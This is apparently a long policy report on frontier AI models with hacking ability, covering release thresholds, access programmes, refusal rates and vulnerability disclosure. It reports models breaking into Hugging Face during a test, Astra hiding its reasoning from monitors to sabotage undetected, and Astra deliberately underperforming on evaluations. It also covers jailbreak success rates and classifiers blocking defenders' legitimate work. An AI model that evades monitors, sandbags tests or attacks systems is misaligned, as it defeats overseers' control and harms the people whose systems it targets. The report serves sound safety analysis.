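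The same ability worries governments that protect secrets, because a cipher already in use could have a similar weakness, and whoever finds it may keep quiet. Encryption is also harder to repair than ordinary software. An intelligence agency can store another country's encrypted messages and wait for a way to read them, and a new cipher protects only the messages sent after people adopt it.

This remains a possibility, and no public result comes close to it. Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to speed up the best attacks on a weakened version of AES, a cipher that protects much of the world's internet traffic and US government secrets. The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster but still completely impractical, and it does not work on full AES. Nobody can test the attack by running it, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct, so human experts are still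 useful for checking such results. Anthropic is more concerned about the many less familiar ciphers that have received little scrutiny. Other models have some of the same skill. The Hacker News (2026) describes a set of 191 tests on which five models broke between six and twelve full-strength schemes.

### Governments that keep flaws secret

Governments don't always want software flaws fixed. Their intelligence agencies use undisclosed flaws to spy on other states, and they start to lose that access once the software's maker issues a patch. An agency that finds a flaw in common software must choose between protecting its country's citizens, who run the same software, and keeping a way into a target. The United States has a formal procedure for this choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in 2017. Officials from several agencies weigh the arguments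 and may decide to keep a flaw secret.

When an intelligence agency keeps a software flaw secret, people outside the agency can be harmed. In 2017 hackers published a tool, reportedly stolen from the NSA, that exploited a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had issued a patch a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. The WannaCry attack then used the same flaw to spread around the world, and English hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments.

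Five of the six officials who signed the Five Eyes statement run the defensive branches of agencies that also spy. Their advice may be excellent, since few people know more about how attackers work. But a company that follows it cannot know which flaws the same agencies are keeping from it. The NSA also used Anthropic's models, and *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in June that parts of the agency had lost access. The NSA's use of the models to test its own networks was plainly defensive. It is unknown whether the agency has also used such models to search for flaws in foreign systems, and it would have good reason not to say.

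More capable models weaken the case for keeping a flaw secret, because other people are more likely to find it too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five rivals each have a 5% chance of finding it independently within a year. The flaw then has a 77% chance of staying secret. If AI raises each rival's chance to 40%, that falls to 8%. An agency might disclose more flaws, because a model can soon find more. It might also use each flaw faster and against more targets before somebody else discovers it, which would be worse for outsiders.

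This choice is even harder in cryptography. Anthropic gave the US government advance copies of its findings on HAWK and AES, which did no obvious harm because neither finding affected a system in use. If a model found a weakness in a cipher that the whole world relied on, a few months' warning would let a government protect its own messages or read everyone else's. Anthropic wants researchers, with help from universities, industry and government, to consider now how they would handle such a discovery.

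*After Mythos*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a central US hub where intelligence agencies and the agencies that defend networks would share information about AI risks. Defenders need this information quickly to patch flaws before attackers use them. They would get it only if the intelligence agencies were willing to disclose flaws they might prefer to keep to themselves.

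## How do developers decide whether to release a model?

The leading AI companies' safety policies follow roughly the same procedure. The developer describes a dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, and tests new models for it. If a model has the ability, the developer works out which safeguards it needs, and people named in the policy decide whether those safeguards are good enough. The policies are similar partly because the companies borrow from one another. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, notes that its criteria for choosing which dangers to track draw partly on Meta's policy, and that the company's internal reports parallel Anthropic's.

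The best-known precedent for holding a model back is GPT-2. OpenAI released it in stages during 2019 because the company was unsure how people would misuse convincing machine-written text. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing in *Claude Mythos*, now considers GPT-2 harmless.

### How OpenAI's procedure works

OpenAI has two thresholds for hacking. A model reaches High if it removes something that currently limits the number of attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI first released a model that it treated as High in February 2026. A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

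- With suitable tools and no human help, it can find unknown flaws in many hardened systems that matter in the real world, and write working exploits for them at every level of severity.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new way of attacking hardened targets and carry out the whole attack.

A model rated High needs strong safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, because it could do serious harm before it is released. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, though the company had rated none of them Critical.

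OpenAI first runs automated tests with warning levels set in advance. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, since a determined attacker would try to get past refusals. It treats the result as a minimum estimate of the model's ability, because somebody may later find a better way to use the same model. Experts can then investigate further. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior OpenAI staff, which also reviews the safeguards and judges whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

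Tests often leave room for doubt. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to comply with Californian and European rules, that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were. This is sensible because the time the company loses by wrongly calling a model dangerous is a much smaller harm than other people could suffer if it wrongly called the model safe.

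The thresholds are vague. OpenAI doesn't say how many systems count as "many" or define "hardened". OpenAI's experts and the security firm Irregular got different results when they tested GPT-6 Astra on hardened targets, so two careful people could have disagreed about whether it was Critical. OpenAI chose the rating that required more work, but a company under more commercial pressure could interpret the same wording differently and choose the less demanding one.

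OpenAI also sets a very high bar for the harm these thresholds are meant to prevent. The Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The document written for regulators sets a much lower bar of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. A theft the size of the $6.3 billion one at Binance in October 2026 would meet the lower bar but fall far short of the higher one. The loss of one clinic's records would meet neither. OpenAI has other safeguards against smaller harms, but no number of such harms would by itself put a model over the Critical threshold.

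### Other companies' thresholds

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* and Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* also have thresholds for hacking. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does not. Its four thresholds concern help with making known chemical or biological weapons, help with making new ones, sabotage by AI systems in sensitive positions, and the automation of research in fields such as weapons and AI.

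| Developer | Hacking ability that crosses the threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Critical) | Exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or new kinds of attack on hardened targets, without human guidance | Safeguards during development as well as before release |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add harm on a severe scale | No general release until an internal body accepts the case that the risk is acceptable |
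| Meta | Automatic takeover of a well-protected company network, automatic exploitation of unknown flaws in popular software, or fraud on a very large scale | No release if the model helps significantly; a halt to development if it uniquely makes the harm possible and safeguards cannot prevent it |
| Anthropic | No separate threshold | Case-by-case judgement |

OpenAI's threshold is the easiest of these to test, because it describes what a model can do. Google DeepMind has to estimate how much harm would follow, which also depends on who the attackers are and how well their targets defend themselves. Meta's strictest rule applies only if its model makes a harm uniquely possible, so it no longer applies once a rival's model can do the same thing. The second company to reach an ability could therefore face a weaker rule than the first, even if its release enables many more attackers.

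### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Before training had finished, Anthropic expected Mythos Preview to be unusually capable. For the first time, the company spent 24 hours checking a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely, in case the model damaged internal systems. Staff got an early version on 24 February 2026. In the following weeks, the company found that the model could independently discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers.

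The Anthropic system card, the safety report published with the model, gives these abilities as the main reason for withholding it from general release, which could have sped up attacks. Like many others, Carlini and colleagues expect AI to favour defenders in the long run, but they warn that careless releases could favour attackers first. Anthropic therefore gave the model to selected companies and open-source developers through Project Glasswing, so that they could start fixing important software before similar models became widely available.

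Anthropic also lacked safeguards that it trusted for a public release and was still developing them for its next generation of models. It monitored its partners' use of the model but did not automatically block suspicious requests, because blocking would have interfered with their defensive work. That arrangement is reasonable for a few dozen vetted organisations, but it would have been reckless for the general public.

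A footnote in Anthropic's system card states that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements." Anthropic had concluded under that policy that catastrophic risks remained low, so it could have sold the model without breaking its own rules.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* offered two readings of the footnote. On the harsher reading, the policy had failed to stop the release of a dangerous model. On the kinder one, Anthropic was only explaining that the danger was specific, not the runaway general ability that the policy addresses. The kinder reading is probably closer to what Anthropic meant, but the criticism still has merit because the company's main safety policy did not cover the ability that its own staff considered too dangerous to release.

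The policy had also recently become less strict. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original version committed Anthropic to pausing development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. The company dropped that commitment in a rewrite that took effect on 24 February, the same day that staff got Mythos Preview. Anthropic argued that a careful developer that paused alone would let less careful ones set the pace, and would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. The shared date is weak evidence that Anthropic dropped the commitment so that it could release Mythos Preview, because a complete rewrite must have taken much longer than the model's first few days in use, and Anthropic then held the model back.

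On 2 April, five days before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require it. Its decision on Mythos Preview was an example of that freedom. But outsiders cannot rely on this freedom as they could on a promise, because the company may decide differently next time.

### How OpenAI delayed and released Astra

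OpenAI made its decision in public over four weeks. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its coming model, Astra, was Critical. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of tests and expert opinion. It tightened security for work on Astra, paused any work that did not yet meet the new standard, and extended its monitoring to everything the model did as an agent. Earlier that week, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, had told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

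By then OpenAI was also dealing with the break-in at Hugging Face, in which Astra had played no part. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

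OpenAI has explained the pause in slightly different ways. It told reporters in August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later it wrote that it had paused the training after the incident to make its systems more secure. The August announcement mentions both the incident and the early results on Astra, and either was probably reason enough. The Critical threshold therefore does not explain the whole pause, since some of it was repair work that the company would have needed to do anyway.

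The largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller-scale work continued. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August, once its new security requirements were in place. On 1 September it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, but that its safeguards were now good enough for release. The model went on sale as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. At first, only a small group of testers could use its full ability in advanced security work.

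Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on how one reads it. Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified what safeguards and security would meet a Critical standard. If this means stopping all work, OpenAI did not comply in August, because it continued any work on Astra that met its stricter requirements. But the halt lasts only until OpenAI *specifies* a standard. OpenAI could argue that it did this on 7 August, when it listed its new controls, so the halt could end almost as soon as it began. This reading is defensible, but it makes the rule much weaker than the word "halt" suggests.

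OpenAI based its case for releasing Astra on two kinds of protection. Refusals and automatic detectors are meant to stop criminals from misusing the model. Better training, along with monitors that read the model's reasoning and can interrupt it, is meant to stop it from attacking anyone on its own initiative. OpenAI considers training the main protection against such attacks and monitoring a backup. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, the monitors flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra about half as often as by GPT-5.6 Sol.

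OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) discloses a weakness in the backup. Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. OpenAI stresses that it had told the model to hide in most of these tests, and that Astra otherwise breaks security rules less often than its predecessor. But if the monitors now miss more violations, a lower number of flags is weaker evidence of good behaviour.

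### Why one company withheld and the other released

Anthropic and OpenAI had made much the same finding, that a model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in important software with little or no human help. They made different decisions partly because they were answering different questions. Under OpenAI's framework, the company judges whether its safeguards are strong enough for the model's ability, and if it believes they are, it can release a model of any ability. Anthropic had no rule about hacking to apply, so it could ask whether a general release was wise.

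The companies also had different safeguards at the time. OpenAI had strengthened its protections against hacking with each launch since February, and had concluded from retrospective tests that its ordinary product safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. In May, Anthropic still considered every company's safeguards too weak for a model like Mythos Preview. By September, OpenAI may have made its safeguards strong enough, or it may have accepted more risk. The public evidence doesn't show which, because each company judged its safeguards by its own standard.

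Timing also made a release easier to justify. In April no public model could do what Mythos Preview did, so a general release would have given attackers something new. By September several other capable models were available. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group should consider the risk other companies' models already pose, although the company has not said how much this counted in Astra's favour.

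The two decisions also differ less than they seem to. In June, two months after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a more capable model in two forms. The public got Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that block hacking tasks, and a small number of trusted partners got Claude Mythos 5 without those safeguards. OpenAI did something similar with Astra. Both companies now sell their best models to everyone but limit the full hacking ability to a few users. The main difference in April was that Anthropic did not yet have a public version it was willing to sell.

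### Can a developer judge its own model?

The company that sets the threshold also runs the tests, judges the safeguards and earns the money from a release. Accountants and drug makers don't approve their own work. Letting AI developers do so could go wrong even if nobody lies, because staff who have worked on a model for months will tend to read an ambiguous result in its favour, particularly when a competitor has just released something similar.

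Ambiguous results are becoming more common because many of the tests are now too easy for the models. Mythos Preview solved every challenge it tried in one well-known set of hacking puzzles, so that test can no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a much more dangerous one. Anthropic acknowledges that its assessments increasingly depend on subjective judgement. Late in its testing of Mythos Preview, it also found some mistakes that could have led it to underestimate the model. Models may even distort the results, since OpenAI found that Astra, when told to, could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught. This mattered little for Astra's hacking rating, which was already the highest possible, but it could matter a great deal for a model that seems to fall just below a threshold.

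Competition affects developers' rules as well as their judgements. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to follow the stricter industry recommendations only if it is confident that its relevant competitors are doing so too. OpenAI's rules allow it to weaken its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that it announces the change publicly, judges that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival. If, hypothetically, OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of serious misuse and the rival's stopped 40%, the last condition would allow OpenAI to drop to 41%. The least careful company can therefore lower the standard for the others, although OpenAI does not appear to have used this clause for Astra.

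A developer can also change its rules. OpenAI said on 18 August, while it was still deciding what to do about Astra, that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework, and Axios reported that a rewrite was already under way. There are good reasons to rewrite the framework, since much of it dates from 2023 and it contains little about what a Critical standard of protection would involve. But a company that rewrites its rules just as a product reaches the top threshold invites suspicion, even if the new rules turn out to be stricter.

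OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by early December. In the April 2025 version, it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but it still linked to that version when it announced on 1 September that Astra had become Critical. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, covers isolation, monitoring and incident handling, but does not seem to be the promised rewrite. OpenAI therefore released its first Critical model under rules that it had already described as needing revision. It has said that the new approach will require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, which suggests tighter rules for development, but nobody outside the company can yet tell whether the rules for release will also be tighter.

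There is also some doubt about who applies the rules. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that in July the company disbanded the team responsible for this work. OpenAI says the team still exists. Outsiders have trouble checking compliance even when they can read the rules. The LessWrong post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that Anthropic missed a deadline in its own policy for explaining how the model changed its assessment of risk. Because the policy is voluntary, nobody outside the company has the power to rule on the complaint.

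Two developments make it somewhat less of a problem that developers judge their own models. In its document for regulators, OpenAI repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word as its top tier for hacking, and adds that it will not release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. OpenAI still decides what is acceptable, but it has now made the statement in a document meant to satisfy the law. In November, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company also gave Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, four outside organisations, a place inside the company to assess its models' behaviour, safeguards and monitoring. They can publish their findings, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The assessors arrived more than two months after Astra's release and cannot veto the next one, but they may make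 it harder for the company to overlook bad news.

### Are the warnings a form of marketing?

Some people suspect that companies exaggerate the danger of their models to sell them. A company that warns that its model can break into almost anything is also telling customers and investors that the model is extremely capable, and the warning gets it meetings with ministers and central bankers. Outsiders have to take some of the evidence on trust. The timing of Astra's release is particularly open to this suspicion, since OpenAI announced that the model was Critical two days before putting it on sale.

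The companies can reply that the warnings cost them money, and more than they would have had to spend on advertising to get attention. Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model for about two months. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays" to its research, and its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored work needs. OpenAI also released Astra 27 days after its first warning, which was a long wait for a company that was releasing a major model about every two months.

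This reply is only moderately convincing. The companies report these costs themselves, and OpenAI had not announced a release date for Astra, so nobody outside the company knows how long the delay was. OpenAI also needed better isolation after the Hugging Face incident, regardless of what it said about Astra. Scarcity can make a product more attractive, and Anthropic's restricted release gave it close relationships with many large companies that might later become customers.

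Outside tests are better evidence. If the companies had mostly invented the danger, the AI Security Institute and Irregular would probably have noticed when they tested the models. The tests cannot show why a company issued a warning, and even a true warning can be good publicity, but the people exposed to a dangerous model need to know whether the warning is true.

The marketing theory also doesn't easily explain some of the companies' disclosures. Anthropic wrote that it was less confident that Mythos Preview fell short of the company's threshold for automating AI research than it had been for any earlier model. On the day it launched Astra, OpenAI told customers that the model was better than its predecessor at hiding its reasoning from the company's monitors.

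## Who gets the full ability, and what does everyone else get?

Developers have several options between selling a model to everyone and withholding it completely. They can sell one model that refuses some requests, offer approved customers a second version that refuses fewer, or train a specialist model for selected security teams. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now combine these options. In early December 2026 their best models were available as follows:

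| Company | General public | Approved security users |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2, which blocks hacking tasks | Claude Mythos 5.2, the same model without those blocks |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra with standard safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer refusals; GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with a further approval |
| Google | Gemini 4 with its usual guardrails | Gemini 4 Argon without cyber guardrails; Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber |

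### Fable and Mythos

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. When someone asked Fable 5 for help with hacking, a separate AI system called a classifier detected the request, and the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened. Mythos 5 had no such block, and Anthropic at first gave it only to organisations that already had Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing.

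More organisations can now apply. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) directs those doing defensive work to the company's Cyber Verification Program. Applicants identify themselves and their organisation, describe their security work, and attest to certain security controls. Enterprise customers and organisations that use the models through Anthropic's programming interface can apply for any of the programme's three tiers, but independent researchers and volunteer maintainers can get only the Defense tier. Both models cost $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output (Gangwar, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*), so approval is a bigger obstacle than price.

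Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable, Mythos and any equally capable later models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests. It says it logs every time an employee looks at the data and does not train new models on it. Some customers may still object. The research firm Forrester warned in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" had become "adjacent concepts".

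### Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI's access programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and investigating break-ins. Daybreak Red also covers simulated attacks and writing exploits, on systems the customer owns or has permission to test.

OpenAI said in September that Blue members would get Astra's advanced security abilities after the first small group of testers. The rollout has been slow. In early November the company was extending the tests to more organisations and individual researchers, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026). At the end of the month, OpenAI still gave Blue members Astra with standard safeguards unless their organisation also had Red approval. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra refuses fewer requests only for Red users, so an ordinary Blue member who wants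 fewer refusals has to use a less capable model, such as GPT-6 Sol.

Individuals who apply for Blue must be adults with a paid plan, pass an identity check and protect their account with a physical security key. OpenAI tightened these rules in the autumn. Individuals cannot apply for Red, which is for businesses. OpenAI asks organisations about their security skills and planned work, and considers whether they could strengthen security more widely. A large contract does not guarantee approval. Members of both tiers sign binding agreements and accept continuous monitoring, according to *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners*. Even after approval, the reduced refusals stay off until someone turns them on.

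GPT-6 Cyber, announced on 5 November, has the tightest limits. OpenAI says it beats Astra on most security tasks. At first only a few Red customers could use it. OpenAI planned to include all of them within weeks, but access still required separate approval at the end of November. Customers can connect their own software to the model only from approved network addresses.

The model's results help explain the caution. Shao reports that researchers used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox and to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. A July study with GPT-5.6 Sol produced less than a fifth as many Linux exploits, but the comparison is hard to interpret without knowing how much computing power each study used.

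Google's Fairwind Program began on 2 September with a small specialist model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) reports that the program has more than 650 partners and gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and makers of widely used technology. Partners must use protections such as multi-factor authentication and give access only to their own security staff. By November, Google was also offering vetted defenders Gemini 4 Argon without its cyber guardrails. Other Google Cloud customers can use the same patching tool as partners, CodeMender, with Google's public models.

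### Results without access to the model

A customer can also benefit from a restricted model without giving it instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. Since August, companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to run Mythos 5 scans on their own code. They receive a list of flaws with suggested patches, which a person must approve, but they cannot ask the model for an exploit.

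OpenAI similarly lets security firms, including CrowdStrike, Cisco and IBM, build its models into products and services for their own customers. This is probably the most useful form of access for a hospital with no security researchers, since it needs working patches much more than a model that can write exploits. A list of flaws would still help an attacker, so these services are safe only if the provider knows whose code it is scanning.

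### What a refusal rate measures

The companies protect their public models with several layers of safeguards. They train the model to decline dangerous requests, run classifiers that check requests and answers, restrict what particular accounts can do, and search past conversations for signs of misuse. OpenAI also makes Astra refuse more kinds of requests from accounts it considers risky. None of these layers is reliable alone. Matthew Ferren, a former US defence official, notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War* that people have bypassed safeguards on public models in some cases, and that unauthorised people have gained access to restricted models.

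OpenAI tested the models' own refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards. As noted earlier, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of these requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. It would be a mistake to conclude that an attacker has an 8.5% chance of success with Astra, because attackers can try again. If every attempt were independent and nothing else stopped the attacker, the chance of getting at least one answer would rise quickly:

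| Attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 8.5% |
| 5 | 93% | 36% |
| 10 | Over 99% | 59% |
| 30 | Almost 100% | 93% |

By this measure, Astra makes an attacker work about six times as hard for the same chance of success. But real attempts are not independent. Repeating a trick may give the same result every time, at least until OpenAI notices one that works.

The other layers matter most against someone who keeps trying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each refused request has a 10% chance of making OpenAI close the account. The attacker's chance of ever getting an answer from that account then falls from near certainty to 48%. If the chance of closure is 50%, the attacker's chance falls to 16%. The attacker can open another account, which is one reason to make people prove who they are before giving them more access.

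Getting one answer may also do an attacker little good, since requests differ greatly in danger. Anthropic sorts them into four categories for Fable 5:

| Category | Examples | Fable 5's response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, authorised break-in tests, finding flaws that other models cannot | Block |
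| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, block a large share |
| Benign | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, apart from mistakes |

A refusal rate counts all these requests equally. A model that refuses 95 of 100 requests but answers five about sabotaging a water system is much more dangerous than one that refuses 80 and answers 20 about well-known flaws.

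The danger of an answer also depends on what attackers could already do without it. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks includes this factor, along with how many tasks a jailbreak works on and how easily people can find and use it. The company's example is Log4Shell, a very serious flaw in a widely used software component. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe, but the same answer today would score zero because every scanner detects it.

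Refusal rates from different companies are hard to compare as well. One of Anthropic's outside testers found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful hacking requests, even when the tester used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. This doesn't show that Fable is safer than Astra, because the two models were tested on different requests and OpenAI's figure leaves out its other layers of protection. Each request in the Fable test was also a single message. Another Anthropic test is closer to real misuse, giving an automated attacker 400 turns to complete a short task and letting it start again when blocked. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it had seen no successful jailbreak of its live system on more realistic tasks, but it said that preventing every jailbreak is probably impossible.

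### What refusals cost defenders

Strict safeguards also stop people who are trying to protect their own systems. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that all the leading models were refusing many defenders' requests at high rates. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security. Safeguards also got in Hugging Face's way when it investigated the July break-in.

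Users complained within days of Fable 5's launch. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that the model had automatically rerouted his routine work on incident response, attack detection and basic forensics. Anthropic later listed incident response as benign, so Lee's requests were probably caught by what the company calls its "safety margin". Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

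Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of Fable sessions involved any rerouting. Defenders can learn very little from that average, because most people use the model for things other than security. If 4% of sessions concerned security and Fable rerouted all of them, the overall rate could still be below 5%. After the US government restricted the model in June, Anthropic trained a stricter classifier, which it acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than the previous one did.

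Approved access solves much of this for those who can get it. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Cyber answered 95% of requests for advanced security work. But the conditions favour organisations that already have good security. A small clinic with no security team would have nobody it could give access to under Google's rules. A volunteer who maintains important open-source software can apply for Blue or for Anthropic's Defense tier, but not for Red. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in free use of its models for organisations that help secure open-source projects, which may reach some of these people indirectly.

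### Should more people have full access?

Ferren would give far more defenders these models, even if some attackers get them too. He compares this to open-source software and to programmes that pay people for reporting flaws, both of which strengthen security overall even though they sometimes reveal flaws to attackers. The comparison is imperfect because defenders also learn about a flaw when someone publishes it, while an attacker who finds one with a model can keep it secret.

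Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity at Georgia Tech and a former White House adviser, argues more narrowly that critical infrastructure, including banks and infrastructure in allied countries, should use "the best AI" to check its own systems for weaknesses (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*). This is more convincing than a general call for openness, because an organisation that scans its own systems can usually act on what it finds. Giving thousands more people the means to find flaws in other people's software could simply add to the backlog of reports awaiting a fix.

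The companies defend tighter limits. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin said Astra's abilities would help defenders, but "without the appropriate safeguards, they could also make attackers more effective". Flynn, a Google vice-president, argues that early access gives trusted defenders time to strengthen their systems before attackers can use the same abilities. Both men work for companies that sell restricted access, but their argument is sound as long as attackers have no equally good alternative. A single malicious customer could do a lot of damage with a model as good at writing exploits as GPT-6 Cyber.

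Tight limits achieve much less once attackers can get the same ability elsewhere. Anthropic accepts this for finding flaws. It wants Fable 5 to block searches for flaws that only the best models can find, but considers it beneficial to allow searches for flaws that many widely available models can find. By that reasoning, the limits should loosen as other models catch up. Anyone can now download Kimi K3.1 Pro, so refusing a hospital's security staff help at the level of Mythos 5 no longer keeps much from a capable attacker. The case for restricting GPT-6 Cyber and the full version of Astra is much stronger, because no open-weight model is known to match them.

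## Does giving defenders first access protect everyone else?

Early access to Mythos Preview has probably made some of the most widely used software safer, because the large companies with access disclosed and fixed far more flaws than before. Nobody has yet shown that this reduced the number of attacks. Volunteers who maintain open-source software have so far fixed only a small share of the flaws Anthropic found in their code.

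### How Project Glasswing works

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 because attackers could have used it as easily as defenders. Through Project Glasswing, it shared the model with eleven other launch partners for defensive work: the cloud providers Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the hardware makers NVIDIA, Cisco, Apple and Broadcom, the bank JPMorganChase, and the non-profit Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million of free use, which let them search a lot of code at little cost.

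A few companies' software runs almost everywhere, so the programme can protect many outsiders by helping those companies fix it. Anthropic applied the same reasoning on 2 June, when it invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Many were in power, water, healthcare and communications, which the first group had barely covered. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need such tools, so even the larger programme reached very few of them. According to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (2026), Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program in October.

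By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they considered serious. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. One bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. But these were the participants' own reports, and most of the flaws were still secret, so outsiders could not check the counts or tell how many flaws the same companies would have found anyway.

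### Firms with the model and firms without it

Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, tried to answer that last question with public records of disclosed vulnerabilities. Because disclosures might have risen in 2026 for other reasons, he compared their growth after the launch at firms with the model to their growth at firms without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a partner goes from 30 disclosures a month to 75 while an excluded firm goes from 10 to 12. Disclosures grew by a factor of 2.5 at the partner and 1.2 at the excluded firm. Dividing the first factor by the second gives about 2, so access is associated with roughly a doubling of disclosures.

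He mainly compares 13 firms with access (the launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms, from October 2025 to September 2026. Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models seven months before the launch, so none of them could join at any point. The Chinese firms make products similar to those of the firms with access, such as phones, routers and operating systems. Anthropic bars Russian firms too, but they publish so few vulnerabilities in the international system that including them doesn't change the results.

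Large firms outside China would be a more natural comparison, and Mosk uses 26 of them as a check. He stops that comparison in May because some of the firms may have got the model in the June expansion, and Anthropic did not name the members. Oracle, for example, disclosed about 28 vulnerabilities a month before the launch, 67 a month in April and May, and more than 700 a month from June to September. If Oracle got the model in June, counting it as a firm without the model would hide much of the model's effect.

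Against the Chinese firms, the partners' disclosures more than doubled. From an average of 29 a month before the launch, this works out at about 36 more per firm each month. The size of the effect depends on the comparison, though:

| Comparison | Estimated rise in partners' disclosures |
|---|---|
| All Chinese firms, to September | About 120% |
| The same, allowing partners their own upward trend since 2024 | About 100% |
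| Only the 27 Chinese technology firms that Mosk identified by name | About 90% |
| All Chinese firms, separating out the effect of Claude Opus 4.6 | About 63% |
| Large non-Chinese firms, to May | About 40% |
| A pretend launch one year earlier | No effect |

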